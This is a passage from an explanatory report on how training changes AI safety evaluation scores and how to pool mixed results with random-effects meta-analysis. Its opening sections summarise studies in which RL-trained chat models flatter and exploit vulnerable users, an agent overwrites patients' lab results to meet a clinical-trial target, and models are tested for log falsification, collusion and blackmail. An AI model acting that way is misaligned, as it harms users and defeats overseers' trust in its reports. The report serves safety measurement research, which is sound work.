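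In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy users simulated by another language model. Half of the users were vulnerable and rewarded responses that encouraged a harmful plan or flattered their political views. One of them, an aspiring fashion model, wanted to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. The other users rewarded sounder answers. A separate judge scored harmful exploitation from 1 to 10, and Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much worse each chat model treated the vulnerable users than the others.

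Eshuijs and colleagues used three environments: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and political questions. In the therapy environment, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84. In the other two, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics. The researchers then changed the advice environment step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results came close to those of the therapy environment only when they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. The researchers suggest that larger models respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed but are also better at detecting and exploiting a subtle wish for validation.

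The effect of model size reversed, though the paper's full title attributes the reversal to safety training. The team compared chat models with base models only in the therapy environment, using two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Both base models learned to exploit vulnerable users, while their chat counterparts did so little or not at all. This suggests that safety training protected the chat models, although they also differ from base models in their other instruction training. The paper provides no evidence that safety training worsened behaviour in the other environments.

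Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reward behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. If earlier training has made harmful advice rare, the model has few chances to learn that such advice is rewarded. Existing benchmarks were of limited help in predicting the outcome. Models that scored as less sycophantic at the start became less exploitative in the advice environment (a correlation of −0.87), but not in the therapy environment (+0.31, not statistically significant). Three human annotators agreed well with the judge that scored exploitation. The rewards from the simulated users are less certain, because a second language model often disagreed with the one that supplied them.

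### Averages close to zero

In the studies above, researchers saw large changes on individual tests. An average can also suggest that training had no effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post, describes an attempt to influence a model through fictional accounts of AI. Some researchers suspect that models trained on many descriptions of treacherous AI learn to act that way. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the right action. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents in which an AI chooses the wrong action, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

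On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good examples ranked first and the one trained on bad examples ranked last, as expected. On agentic evaluations, which test for covert rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. But the copy trained on good examples was the best of the three on Subagent Collusion and Log Falsification and the worst on Long Document Verification. In conversational tests, it behaved better than the copy trained on bad examples in a blackmail scenario but did worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

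Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well on all seven conversational evaluations as models trained on neither. OpenAI hypothesises that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in later training, but notes that the documents could instead have made the models better at recognising tests. Each condition had a single training run, and the significance finding applies to the averages, so some of the differences between individual evaluations may be noise.

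Changes can also cancel out across companies. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30. One model made the other 25 patients eligible by overwriting their laboratory results in the database. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the agent is told it must meet the target and one in which it is only encouraged to. Four language models rated the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 5, and a median rating of 3 or more counted as a violation.

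A revision of the paper compares nine models with their predecessors:

| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
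| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Violations rose by an average of only 1.3 points, with decreases in five families and increases in four. These figures make the record look more balanced than it is, because only the increases for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero, and none of the five decreases does. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the scenarios and comparing both versions on the same ones. Average severity improved more clearly, falling by more than noise would explain for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

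GPT-5.5, which outscored GPT-5.4 on all three of Xu and Wu's capability tests, committed violations more than three times as often as GPT-5.1. The cause is unknown, and Li and colleagues say their benchmark can't support causal claims about training. It also measures only one kind of misconduct. The results show that newer models are not reliably safer, but they don't show that any single update improved some safety behaviours and worsened others.

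### How common are mixed results?

These experiments show that training often has mixed effects on safety under the conditions that the researchers chose. This happens with several training methods and model families, and some of the changes are too large or too consistent to be noise. The best evidence that a single model can improve in one respect and worsen in another comes from the StrongREJECT results in consistency training, the tests of multilingual models in two languages and the second stage of RSI Arena.

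How often this happens in commercial training is unknown. Researchers have more reason to publish a surprising regression than an uneventful update, and several of these experiments were designed to make problems likely. Africa and Mani started with faulty models, Eshuijs and colleagues rewarded exploitation, and the agents in RSI Arena had no instructions about safety. Most of the models were also much smaller than leading commercial ones. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits used data meant to improve behaviour, and significant declines were rarer, occurring in three of 53 evaluations. But companies also choose what to publish, and may abandon an unsuccessful training method without reporting it.

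Estimating how often training improves some safety behaviours and worsens others would require results from every training change that a developer tried, including those it rejected, with the uncertainty of each effect. Just counting improvements and declines would be unreliable even with complete records. If training had no real effect on an evaluation, noise would still produce a decline about half the time, and a larger suite would contain more such declines.

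## Pooling a suite with a random-effects model

A pooled effect, unlike a count of gains and declines, reflects how large each effect is and how precisely the developer measured it. Mistakes in the standard errors therefore affect the pooled estimate.

### Paired and unpaired standard errors

For two models that answer the same questions, Miller gives the standard error of the effect as

SE(effect) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

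where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. Suppose that each score has a standard error of 2 points, about what 625 questions provide when a model passes half of them. With r = 0.5, the effect also has a standard error of 2, the figure in the invented suite. An analyst who treated the samples as separate would drop the last term and get 2.8.

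Asking each question several times reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If the analyst also averages many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough. The returns diminish because extra answers don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

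### Percentage points and log odds

Suppose that a model improves from 50% to 56% on a coding test, while its score for refusing dangerous requests slips from 99% to 97%. The average effect is +2 points, yet the failure rate on the safety test has tripled. An analyst can reflect this by measuring effects as differences in log odds:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of items that the model passes. The coding gain is then +0.24 and the safety decline −1.12, for an average of −0.44. The two scales disagree about whether the model improved.

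The scale also affects how much each evaluation counts, because pooling gives more weight to more precise effects. With separate samples of 500 items, a change from 95% to 98% has a smaller standard error than a change from 50% to 53% in percentage points (1.2 against 3.2), but a larger one in log odds (0.38 against 0.13).

Researchers often transform bounded scores for these reasons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes tests of bias and safety, reports effects on pass-or-fail outcomes as odds ratios, the exponentials of differences in log odds. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) applied a similar transformation to 890 measurements of how well language models agree with humans when grading schoolwork.

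Log odds have drawbacks too. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so an analyst could not directly enter the result of Claude Opus 4.7, which committed no violations on ODCV-Bench. A reader also can't tell from a change of −1.12 how many more dangerous requests the model will answer. When scores lie near a limit, it makes sense to pool in log odds but report each effect in points. The invented suite stays in points, which is reasonable if most of its scores are in the middle of the range.

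### Variation between training runs

The standard errors so far leave out one source of noise, the randomness of training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this for safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of harmless instructions, training five copies for each combination of model and data. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. After four passes through one dataset, one Llama copy complied with 73% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and another with 82%. This was the largest gap in the study, but it is about three times the standard error expected from 440 prompts, even without pairing.

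Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every combination, although the size of the increase varied. Smaller effects were less reliable. For example, the Llama copies complied more often on average at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one copy might have concluded the opposite. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores, so part of the variation came from randomness in the answers.

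Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different seeds. They observed that the standard deviation between seeds was generally well below the 95% confidence interval for the same benchmark, which extends 1.96 standard errors from the score. But the standard deviation was larger than one standard error on five of the 14 benchmarks they list, including Big Bench Hard (0.87 points against 0.55) and Natural Questions (0.60 against 0.53). On COPA, which has only 100 questions, it was about half the standard error.

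If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and the developer trains each model R times, then approximately

SE(effect)² = s² + 2σ² / R

where s is the standard error from item sampling. With s = 2, σ = 2 and one run of each model, the standard error rises from 2 to 3.5. The gain of 4 points in avoiding reward hacking would no longer be significant, while the 8-point decline in avoiding sycophancy still would be. Five runs of each would bring the standard error down to 2.4.

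### Common-effect and random-effects models

The simplest way to pool assumes that the intervention has exactly the same true effect on every evaluation. In this common-effect model, the measured effect on evaluation i is

y_i = μ + e_i

where μ is the shared effect and e_i is measurement error with variance s_i². Each evaluation receives the weight 1/s_i², so one with twice the standard error of another counts a quarter as much.

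A random-effects model lets the true effects differ:

y_i = θ_i + e_i, with θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here θ_i is the true effect on evaluation i. The second expression means that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A measured effect now differs from μ for two reasons, so its variance is s_i² + τ² and its weight is

w_i = 1 / (s_i² + τ²)

Both models estimate μ as the weighted average of the effects, with standard error 1/√(sum of weights). A large τ² makes the weights nearly equal, because measuring one evaluation very precisely then reveals little about the others.

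Every standard error in the invented suite is 2, so the evaluations have equal weights and the common-effect and random-effects models both give +6. If the developer asked 16 times as many sycophancy questions, the standard error for sycophancy would fall to 0.5, and that evaluation would have 70% of the weight in the common-effect model. The common-effect estimate would then fall to −3.1, even with every measured effect unchanged. The random-effects estimate would stay just below +6.

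### Estimating τ²

Analysts don't know τ² and have to estimate it from the data. Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird devised the method that many software packages use by default. It begins with the common-effect estimate, μ_C, and adds up the squared distances of the effects from it, each divided by its error variance:

Q = Σ (y_i − μ_C)² / s_i²

If k evaluations shared one true effect, Q would be about k − 1 on average. Differences between the true effects increase it, and the method attributes any excess to τ²:

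τ² = ( Q − (k − 1) ) / C, where C = Σa_i − Σa_i² / Σa_i and a_i = 1/s_i²

If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero.

In the invented suite, the squared distances from the mean of 6 add up to 266, and dividing by the error variance, 4, gives Q = 66.5. Noise alone would produce about 7. Each a_i is 0.25, so C = 2 − 0.5/2 = 1.75, and τ² = 59.5/1.75 = 34. The true effects therefore have an estimated standard deviation of 5.8 points, almost as large as the mean. Because the standard errors are equal, subtracting the error variance from the observed variance of the eight effects, 38, gives the same τ². Most of the spread comes from the sycophancy evaluation, without which τ² would be 3.

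Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 ways of estimating τ² in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*. They reported that the DerSimonian–Laird method can underestimate τ², especially when it is large, and that two alternatives did better in simulations. Restricted maximum likelihood chooses the value that best fits the data, after allowing for μ also being an estimate. The Paule–Mandel method adjusts τ² until the squared distances, weighted by 1/(s_i² + τ²), add up to k − 1.

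All three give 34 for the invented suite because its standard errors are equal, but they can differ widely when the standard errors are unequal. With the larger sycophancy test, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate rises to 109 and the Paule–Mandel estimate to about 37. The conventional 95% interval for μ would then run from −1.4 to 13.3 with DerSimonian–Laird and from 1.4 to 10.2 with Paule–Mandel, so the average gain would be significant only with Paule–Mandel.

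Eight evaluations are also too few to estimate τ precisely. The Q-profile method, which Veroniki and colleagues recommend for this purpose, finds the values of τ² that are compatible with the observed spread. For the original suite, it gives a 95% interval for τ of 3.6 to 12.4 points.

The estimate of τ² also includes any noise that the standard errors omit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard errors in the invented suite were 4 points, τ² would be 22 rather than 34. If each training run shifted each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, 8 of the 34 would come from chance variation in training. An analyst would then mistake some of the chance variation in one pair of runs for lasting differences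 in how the intervention affects each evaluation.

### Three intervals for the same average

The pooled effect in the invented suite is +6 in each of these analyses, but the intervals differ:

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 0.71 | 1.96 | 4.61 to 7.39 |
| Random effects, normal | 2.18 | 1.96 | 1.73 to 10.27 |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 2.18 | 2.36 | 0.85 to 11.15 |

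The common-effect interval reflects only measurement error, with a standard error of √(4/8). The random-effects interval also reflects chance variation in which evaluations entered the suite, so its standard error is √(38/8). Asking more questions in each evaluation could shrink the common-effect interval towards zero, but the random-effects interval would remain wide unless the developer added more evaluations.

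The random-effects interval based on the normal distribution still treats τ² as if it were known exactly. The Hartung–Knapp method allows for the uncertainty by taking its multiplier from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails when k is small. It also rescales the standard error according to how widely the observed effects scatter. In this suite the scaling factor is exactly 1, so only the multiplier changes.

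IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated meta-analyses of treatments with no average effect, so a test at the 5% level should give a significant result in 5% of them. With ten trials of equal size and varying amounts of heterogeneity, the rate was 5.6 to 8.8% with the conventional method and 4.8 to 5.6% with Hartung–Knapp. They also reanalysed 689 medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database. Of the 315 that were significant with the conventional method, 79 were not significant with Hartung–Knapp.

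Hartung–Knapp works less well when standard errors are very unequal or there are few studies. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, give an example with three genetic studies of childhood arthritis. The estimate of τ² was zero, and because the three results happened to lie close together, the rescaling cut the standard error by almost half. They recommend a modified version that never scales the standard error down. In the example, only the modified interval included zero. The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* recommends Hartung–Knapp as the primary method. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, accept it as a possible replacement but advise reporting conventional results alongside it. Reporting both is easy for a suite of eight evaluations, and a conclusion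 is weak if it changes with the method.

### What the pooled effect describes

In a random-effects model, μ is the mean true effect over a population of evaluations, and the model treats those in the suite as random draws from it. But developers choose evaluations that are well known, cheap to run or relevant to what they hoped to improve. Nobody drew the invented suite from a list of all possible evaluations, and it isn't clear what such a list would contain, or even whether sycophancy would have one entry or 50.

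The same problem arises with the questions inside a benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues want evaluators to say which measure they are estimating, but don't recommend one for every purpose.

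A developer may want to estimate the average effect on these eight evaluations only. The appropriate model is then what Veroniki and colleagues call the fixed-effects model (plural), which treats the true effects as separate constants that may differ. For an unweighted mean, its interval is again 4.6 to 7.4. That interval is defensible as a statement about the average of the eight, but not as a claim that the intervention improves everything by about 6 points.

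The other option is to generalise, which requires a defined population of evaluations. For example, a developer could list every published evaluation of honesty that meets stated criteria, then run all of them or a random selection. The estimate of μ would then describe evaluations that meet those criteria. If the developer instead picked the tests on which the intervention looked promising, the estimate of μ would be biased upwards, and widening the interval or improving the estimate of τ² would not correct the bias.

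### The case for pooling and the main objection

Although pooling can hide a regression, it can also detect effects too small to show up in any one evaluation. Suppose an intervention lowers scores by 2 points on each of eight sycophancy tests, each with a standard error of 2. A typical result would be one standard error below zero, and most would not be significant. The pooled effect would have a standard error of 0.7, so it would typically be almost three standard errors below zero.

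Pooling also limits selective reporting, because a developer who commits in advance to the suite and the method can't later advertise only the largest gains. It is also useful when an intervention is meant to instil a general trait, as in the OpenAI experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues. If a model is trained on a few kinds of conversation and tested on many evaluations that don't resemble them, a positive μ is evidence that the trait generalises.

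The objection to pooling is that an average over different harms is not a meaningful measure of safety. Better resistance to jailbreaks does not help a user whom the model flatters into a bad investment. The pooled effect still lets a gain on one offset a loss on the other, with weights that depend on the standard errors and the contents of the suite, not on how serious each harm is. A random-effects model widens the interval, but its main result is still the average effect, μ.

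This objection is decisive for release decisions, which depend on particular behaviours. It is weaker when the evaluations measure one harm in several ways, as the eight sycophancy tests do, or when the question is whether training generalised. Even then, the true effect on some evaluations can be negative when the mean is positive, so the developer also has to report τ and the individual effects.

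### Evaluations that are not independent

The standard formulas assume that errors on different evaluations are independent, but in a suite they are often correlated. If one language model judges several evaluations and gives long answers higher scores, an intervention that lengthens answers will raise all of those scores. Two evaluations may also share prompts. Every effect in the suite compares the same two trained models, so if the intervention run happened to produce a generally better model, all the effects will be too high.

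If every pair of measurement errors has correlation ρ and every standard error is s, the error variance of the mean is

( s² / k ) × ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

With eight evaluations, s = 2 and ρ = 0.3, the sampling variance of the average rises from 0.5 to 1.55. The interval for the average of these eight evaluations widens from 4.6–7.4 to 3.6–8.4. The random-effects interval changes less, from 1.7–10.3 to about 1.2–10.8, because most of its width comes from τ². Shared errors also make the effects look more alike than they are, so the estimate of τ² should be 35.2 rather than 34.

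True effects can be related as well. Section by section, a suite may contain clusters of similar tests, and a multilevel model gives each cluster its own component:

y_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij + e_ij

Here u_j is what the evaluations in cluster j have in common, v_ij is specific to one evaluation and e_ij is measurement error. Adding two more sycophancy evaluations at −8 would lower the unweighted mean of the invented suite to +3.2. If all three sycophancy evaluations share one true effect, a multilevel model will treat them almost as a single evaluation, and the pooled effect will return to nearly +6. Whether that is desirable depends on the question, since a developer might have added the tests because sycophancy matters more.

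Robust variance estimation leaves the pooled effect alone and corrects its standard error. The analyst has to say which evaluations belong together but doesn't need to know how strongly they correlate. For an unweighted mean of k effects, the calculation is

SE² = Σ_j ( sum of residuals in cluster j )² / k²

where a residual is an effect minus the mean. Residuals that point the same way within a cluster reinforce one another before the squaring. In the enlarged suite of ten, the standard error is 2.41 if every evaluation counts as independent and 3.65 if the three sycophancy evaluations form a cluster. Miller's clustered standard errors apply the same idea to related questions within one evaluation. Robust estimates are unreliable with few clusters, however, and need a small-sample correction in a suite of this size.

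Neither method solves the problem of having only one pair of trained models. All the effects then belong to a single cluster, and no analysis can estimate the variation between clusters from a single cluster, so the developer has to train more models.

### Hierarchical models of individual answers

Pooling usually takes two steps, with an effect and a standard error for each evaluation first and a combined estimate second. A hierarchical model can do both at once, starting from the individual answers. For pass-or-fail items it might take this form:

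log odds of a pass = difficulty of the question + θ_i (intervention model only), with θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

This avoids infinite log odds when a model passes every item and doesn't treat the standard errors as known. The method has precedents in machine learning. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analysed two classifiers jointly across many datasets and estimated the differences between them more accurately than separate averages did.

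Keller and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals. It also separates differences in performance between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which the language models averaged about 83%. They were more consistent on individual table-reading questions than on individual formal-logic questions, but their performance varied more across the table-reading questions. A developer could use the same breakdown to see whether a decline affects a few questions or all of them.

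*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such models, which treats answers as nested within questions, benchmarks and broader domains. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all answers is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval. It weights the domains equally instead of by number of questions, which is more sensible but is still a choice about what to measure.

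Luettgau and colleagues also recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional intervals are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is stricter, and its software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. A hierarchical model can work with so little data because it also uses information from the other evaluations, which pulls each estimate towards the rest.

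The prior on τ, a distribution chosen before the analysis to describe which values are plausible, partly determines how strongly the model pulls estimates together. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 in log odds, yet the two domains are about 1.8 apart. The domain estimates still moved little because they were based on thousands of answers. In a suite with 20 sycophancy items, an equally narrow prior could pull a real regression most of the way towards the gains on the other evaluations. A developer should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior before reporting that nothing declined.

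## Measuring and plotting disagreement between evaluations

Meta-analysts use Cochran's Q, I², τ and the prediction interval to describe how much the effects behind a pooled estimate differ. These statistics measure different things, and the most widely reported, I², is a poor indicator of whether any evaluation score regressed.

### Four measures of disagreement

Cochran's Q is the sum of squared distances used in the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ². It can also be used to test whether the effects differ by more than noise would explain. If all k evaluations shared one true effect, Q would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the invented suite, Q is 66.5 on 7 degrees of freedom. Noise alone would produce a value this large less than once in a billion suites, so the true effects almost certainly differ.

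Q is less useful for judging how much the evaluations differ. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* (Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test often misses real differences when there are few studies and detects trivial ones when there are many large studies. A non-significant Q therefore means only that the analyst has not detected heterogeneity.

I² turns Q into a proportion:

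I² = max( 0, (Q − df) / Q )

Noise contributes about df to Q, so the numerator is the excess over noise. I² is thus the estimated share of the observed variation that comes from differences between the true effects. For the invented suite it is (66.5 − 7)/66.5, or 89%. When every standard error equals s, as here, the same figure follows from

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

which gives 34/(34 + 4). Because s² is in the denominator, I² measures the true differences relative to the noise and has no units. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, call what it measures "inconsistency" to distinguish it from the absolute amount of heterogeneity. Higgins was one of the two statisticians who introduced I² in 2002. Informally, they suggest, it reflects how far the confidence intervals of the studies fail to overlap.

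The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, measures heterogeneity in absolute terms. It is 5.8 points in the invented suite. If the true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 6 points, about two thirds of them lie between 0 and 12.

The prediction interval combines τ with the pooled effect to give the range in which an analyst expects the true effect on a new, comparable evaluation to fall. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, use the formula

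prediction interval = μ ± t × √( τ² + SE(μ)² )

where μ is the pooled effect and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the invented suite, this is 6 ± 2.36 × √(34 + 4.75), or −8.7 to 20.7. An older version with k − 2 degrees of freedom gives −9.2 to 21.2. Siemens and colleagues prefer k − 1 because the prediction interval then equals the confidence interval when τ is zero.

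The Hartung–Knapp confidence interval for the average gain on the same suite, 0.9 to 11.1, lies entirely above zero. The prediction interval can still extend below zero because it describes the result of one further evaluation rather than the average. The average gain is probably real, but a comparable evaluation could still show a decline of several points.

An analyst can also estimate how often that would happen. Under the normal model, the share of comparable evaluations with a true effect below zero is

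share = Φ( −μ / τ ) = Φ( −6 / 5.8 ) ≈ 15%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Siemens and colleagues recommend reporting such shares, but calculate them from the t distribution behind the prediction interval, which allows for some of the uncertainty in the estimates. Their method gives 18%. They also count only changes large enough to matter. In one of their examples, exercise programmes improved the quality of life of heart-failure patients by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point questionnaire. With 5 points as the threshold in either direction, they expected a relevant benefit in 65% of comparable studies and relevant harm in 2.6%. If a developer regarded only declines of more than 2 points as harmful, the expected share for the invented suite would be 12%.

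These figures depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. The prediction interval extends to +21, although the largest observed gain is 12, because one large decline widens a symmetrical model in both directions. The figures also depend on what counts as a comparable evaluation, which is as unclear here as it was for the pooled effect. The 15% figure does not identify which evaluations would regress.

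### How the measures respond to changes in the suite

Three variations on the invented suite show how I² can mislead. The first adds 14 points to every effect. The second keeps the original effects but raises every standard error from 2 to 6. The third omits the sycophancy evaluation.

| Suite | Mean effect | Lowest effect | Q | I² | τ | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +6 | −8 | 66.5 | 89% | 5.8 | −8.7 to 20.7 |
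| 14 points added | +20 | +6 | 66.5 | 89% | 5.8 | 5.3 to 34.7 |
| Standard errors of 6 | +6 | −8 | 7.4 | 5% | 1.4 | −0.1 to 12.1 |
| Without sycophancy | +8 | +4 | 10.5 | 43% | 1.7 | 3.1 to 12.9 |

Adding 14 points to every effect turns the regression into a gain of 6 but leaves I² at 89%, because I² depends only on the distances between effects and on their standard errors. A reader therefore can't tell from I² alone whether a suite contains a serious regression or improved on every evaluation. The prediction interval differs between the two suites, lying above zero only in the one with the higher effects.

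With about 70 questions per evaluation instead of 625, the developer would get standard errors of 6, and I² would fall to 5%. That estimate is reasonable because noise of that size could produce nearly all of the observed spread, but it doesn't show that the evaluations agree. The sycophancy score would still be down 8 points, with a confidence interval from −19.8 to 3.8, so the developer could no longer tell whether the decline is real.

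The prediction interval is also misleading in this case. It becomes much narrower, although the developer knows less than before, because the formula treats the estimate of τ, which has dropped to 1.4, as if it were correct. The Q-profile confidence interval for τ is wide, running from 0 to 11 points, which includes both perfect agreement and almost twice the heterogeneity of the original suite.

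Without the sycophancy evaluation, the other seven agree fairly well. Q is no longer significant (p = 0.11), and the prediction interval suggests that a comparable evaluation would gain at least 3 points. A developer who had never tested sycophancy would have obtained the same results, but the sycophancy result, −8, is far outside the interval. These statistics can only describe the kinds of variation already present in the suite.

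### Why "low" and "high" mislead

Many researchers describe an I² of 25% as low, 50% as moderate and 75% as high. Higgins and López-López trace these labels to a 2003 article in the *BMJ*, which proposed them tentatively, for randomized trials only, and warned that they would not suit all circumstances. In 2008 the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard manual for medical reviews, replaced them with overlapping ranges, so an I² of 55% may represent either moderate or substantial heterogeneity. Researchers in many fields have still treated the original cut-offs as fixed rules. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* advises against attaching any such labels to I².

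The typical value of I² varies widely with the type of data. Higgins and López-López cite a median of 22% in medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes and 96.9% in prevalence studies, which measure how common a condition is. Prevalence studies often draw on very large surveys, so even trivial differences between them are large relative to sampling error.

I² will also rise in AI evaluation as developers ask more questions. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and each standard error is half a point, I² is 80%, although few developers would care about such small differences. With standard errors of 10 points, I² for the invented suite would be only about 25%, despite its considerable heterogeneity. The usual labels would therefore describe the suite with the smaller true differences as the more heterogeneous one.

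I² also depends on the scale. Suppose an intervention doubles the odds of passing on every evaluation. A score of 50% rises to 66.7%, and a score of 90% rises to 94.7%. The two effects are identical in log odds, so there is no heterogeneity, but in percentage points they are +16.7 and +4.7. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair-wise meta-analysis* identifies 2,084 medical meta-analyses in which I² was zero for log odds ratios and shows that it could be considerably higher for risk differences, which correspond to effects in percentage points.

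Even on one scale, I² can depend on the formula. Higgins and López-López applied several published versions to 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and obtained values from 47% to 94%, with the standard version giving 92%. When standard errors are unequal, analysts have to choose a "typical" error variance and a way to estimate τ², and these choices account for the range. A report should therefore identify the formula. Higgins and López-López recommend giving τ and a prediction interval to describe the actual amount of heterogeneity.

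### Estimates from few evaluations

With only eight evaluations, all these measures are imprecise. The 95% interval for τ in the invented suite, 3.6 to 12.4 points, corresponds to an I² between 76% and 97%.

Siemens and colleagues show how to carry this uncertainty over to the prediction interval, by recalculating it with the lower and upper limits for τ². In the heart-failure example, which had 22 studies, the expected share with relevant harm ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. The same calculation for the invented suite gives:

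| Value of τ | 95% prediction interval | Expected share of regressions (normal model) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (lower limit) | −3 to 15 | 5% |
| 5.8 (estimate) | −9 to 21 | 15% |
| 12.4 (upper limit) | −25 to 37 | 31% |

The conclusion that some comparable evaluations would regress holds throughout, but the data hardly determine how many. A developer who reported only "15%" would give a false impression of precision.

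Siemens and colleagues consider five studies potentially sufficient when the question is narrow and the studies are large and similar, but otherwise prefer at least ten. A suite that ranges from mathematics to sycophancy is broad, so the preference for ten applies. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* also sets the general minimum at ten and recommends bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, for smaller collections. Having more studies doesn't remove every difficulty, and *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution even with methods whose intervals have the right coverage on average, since an average over many meta-analyses guarantees little about any one interval.

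An I² of zero is especially easy to misread in small suites. Hurley (2025) warns in *Systematic reviews and the Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy; past, present and future* that an apparent absence of heterogeneity among a few studies gives false reassurance.

### Leaving out one evaluation at a time

A leave-one-out analysis repeats the calculation k times, omitting a different evaluation each time. In the invented suite, only omitting sycophancy makes a large difference. Omitting any other evaluation leaves I² between 89% and 91% and the mean between 5.1 and 6.3.

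The analyst can also compare each effect with what the other evaluations predict. For sycophancy, the other seven have a mean of 8 and a τ² of 3. A measured effect on a similar evaluation should then have a standard deviation of

√( τ² + SE(μ)² + s² ) = √( 3 + 1 + 4 ) = 2.8

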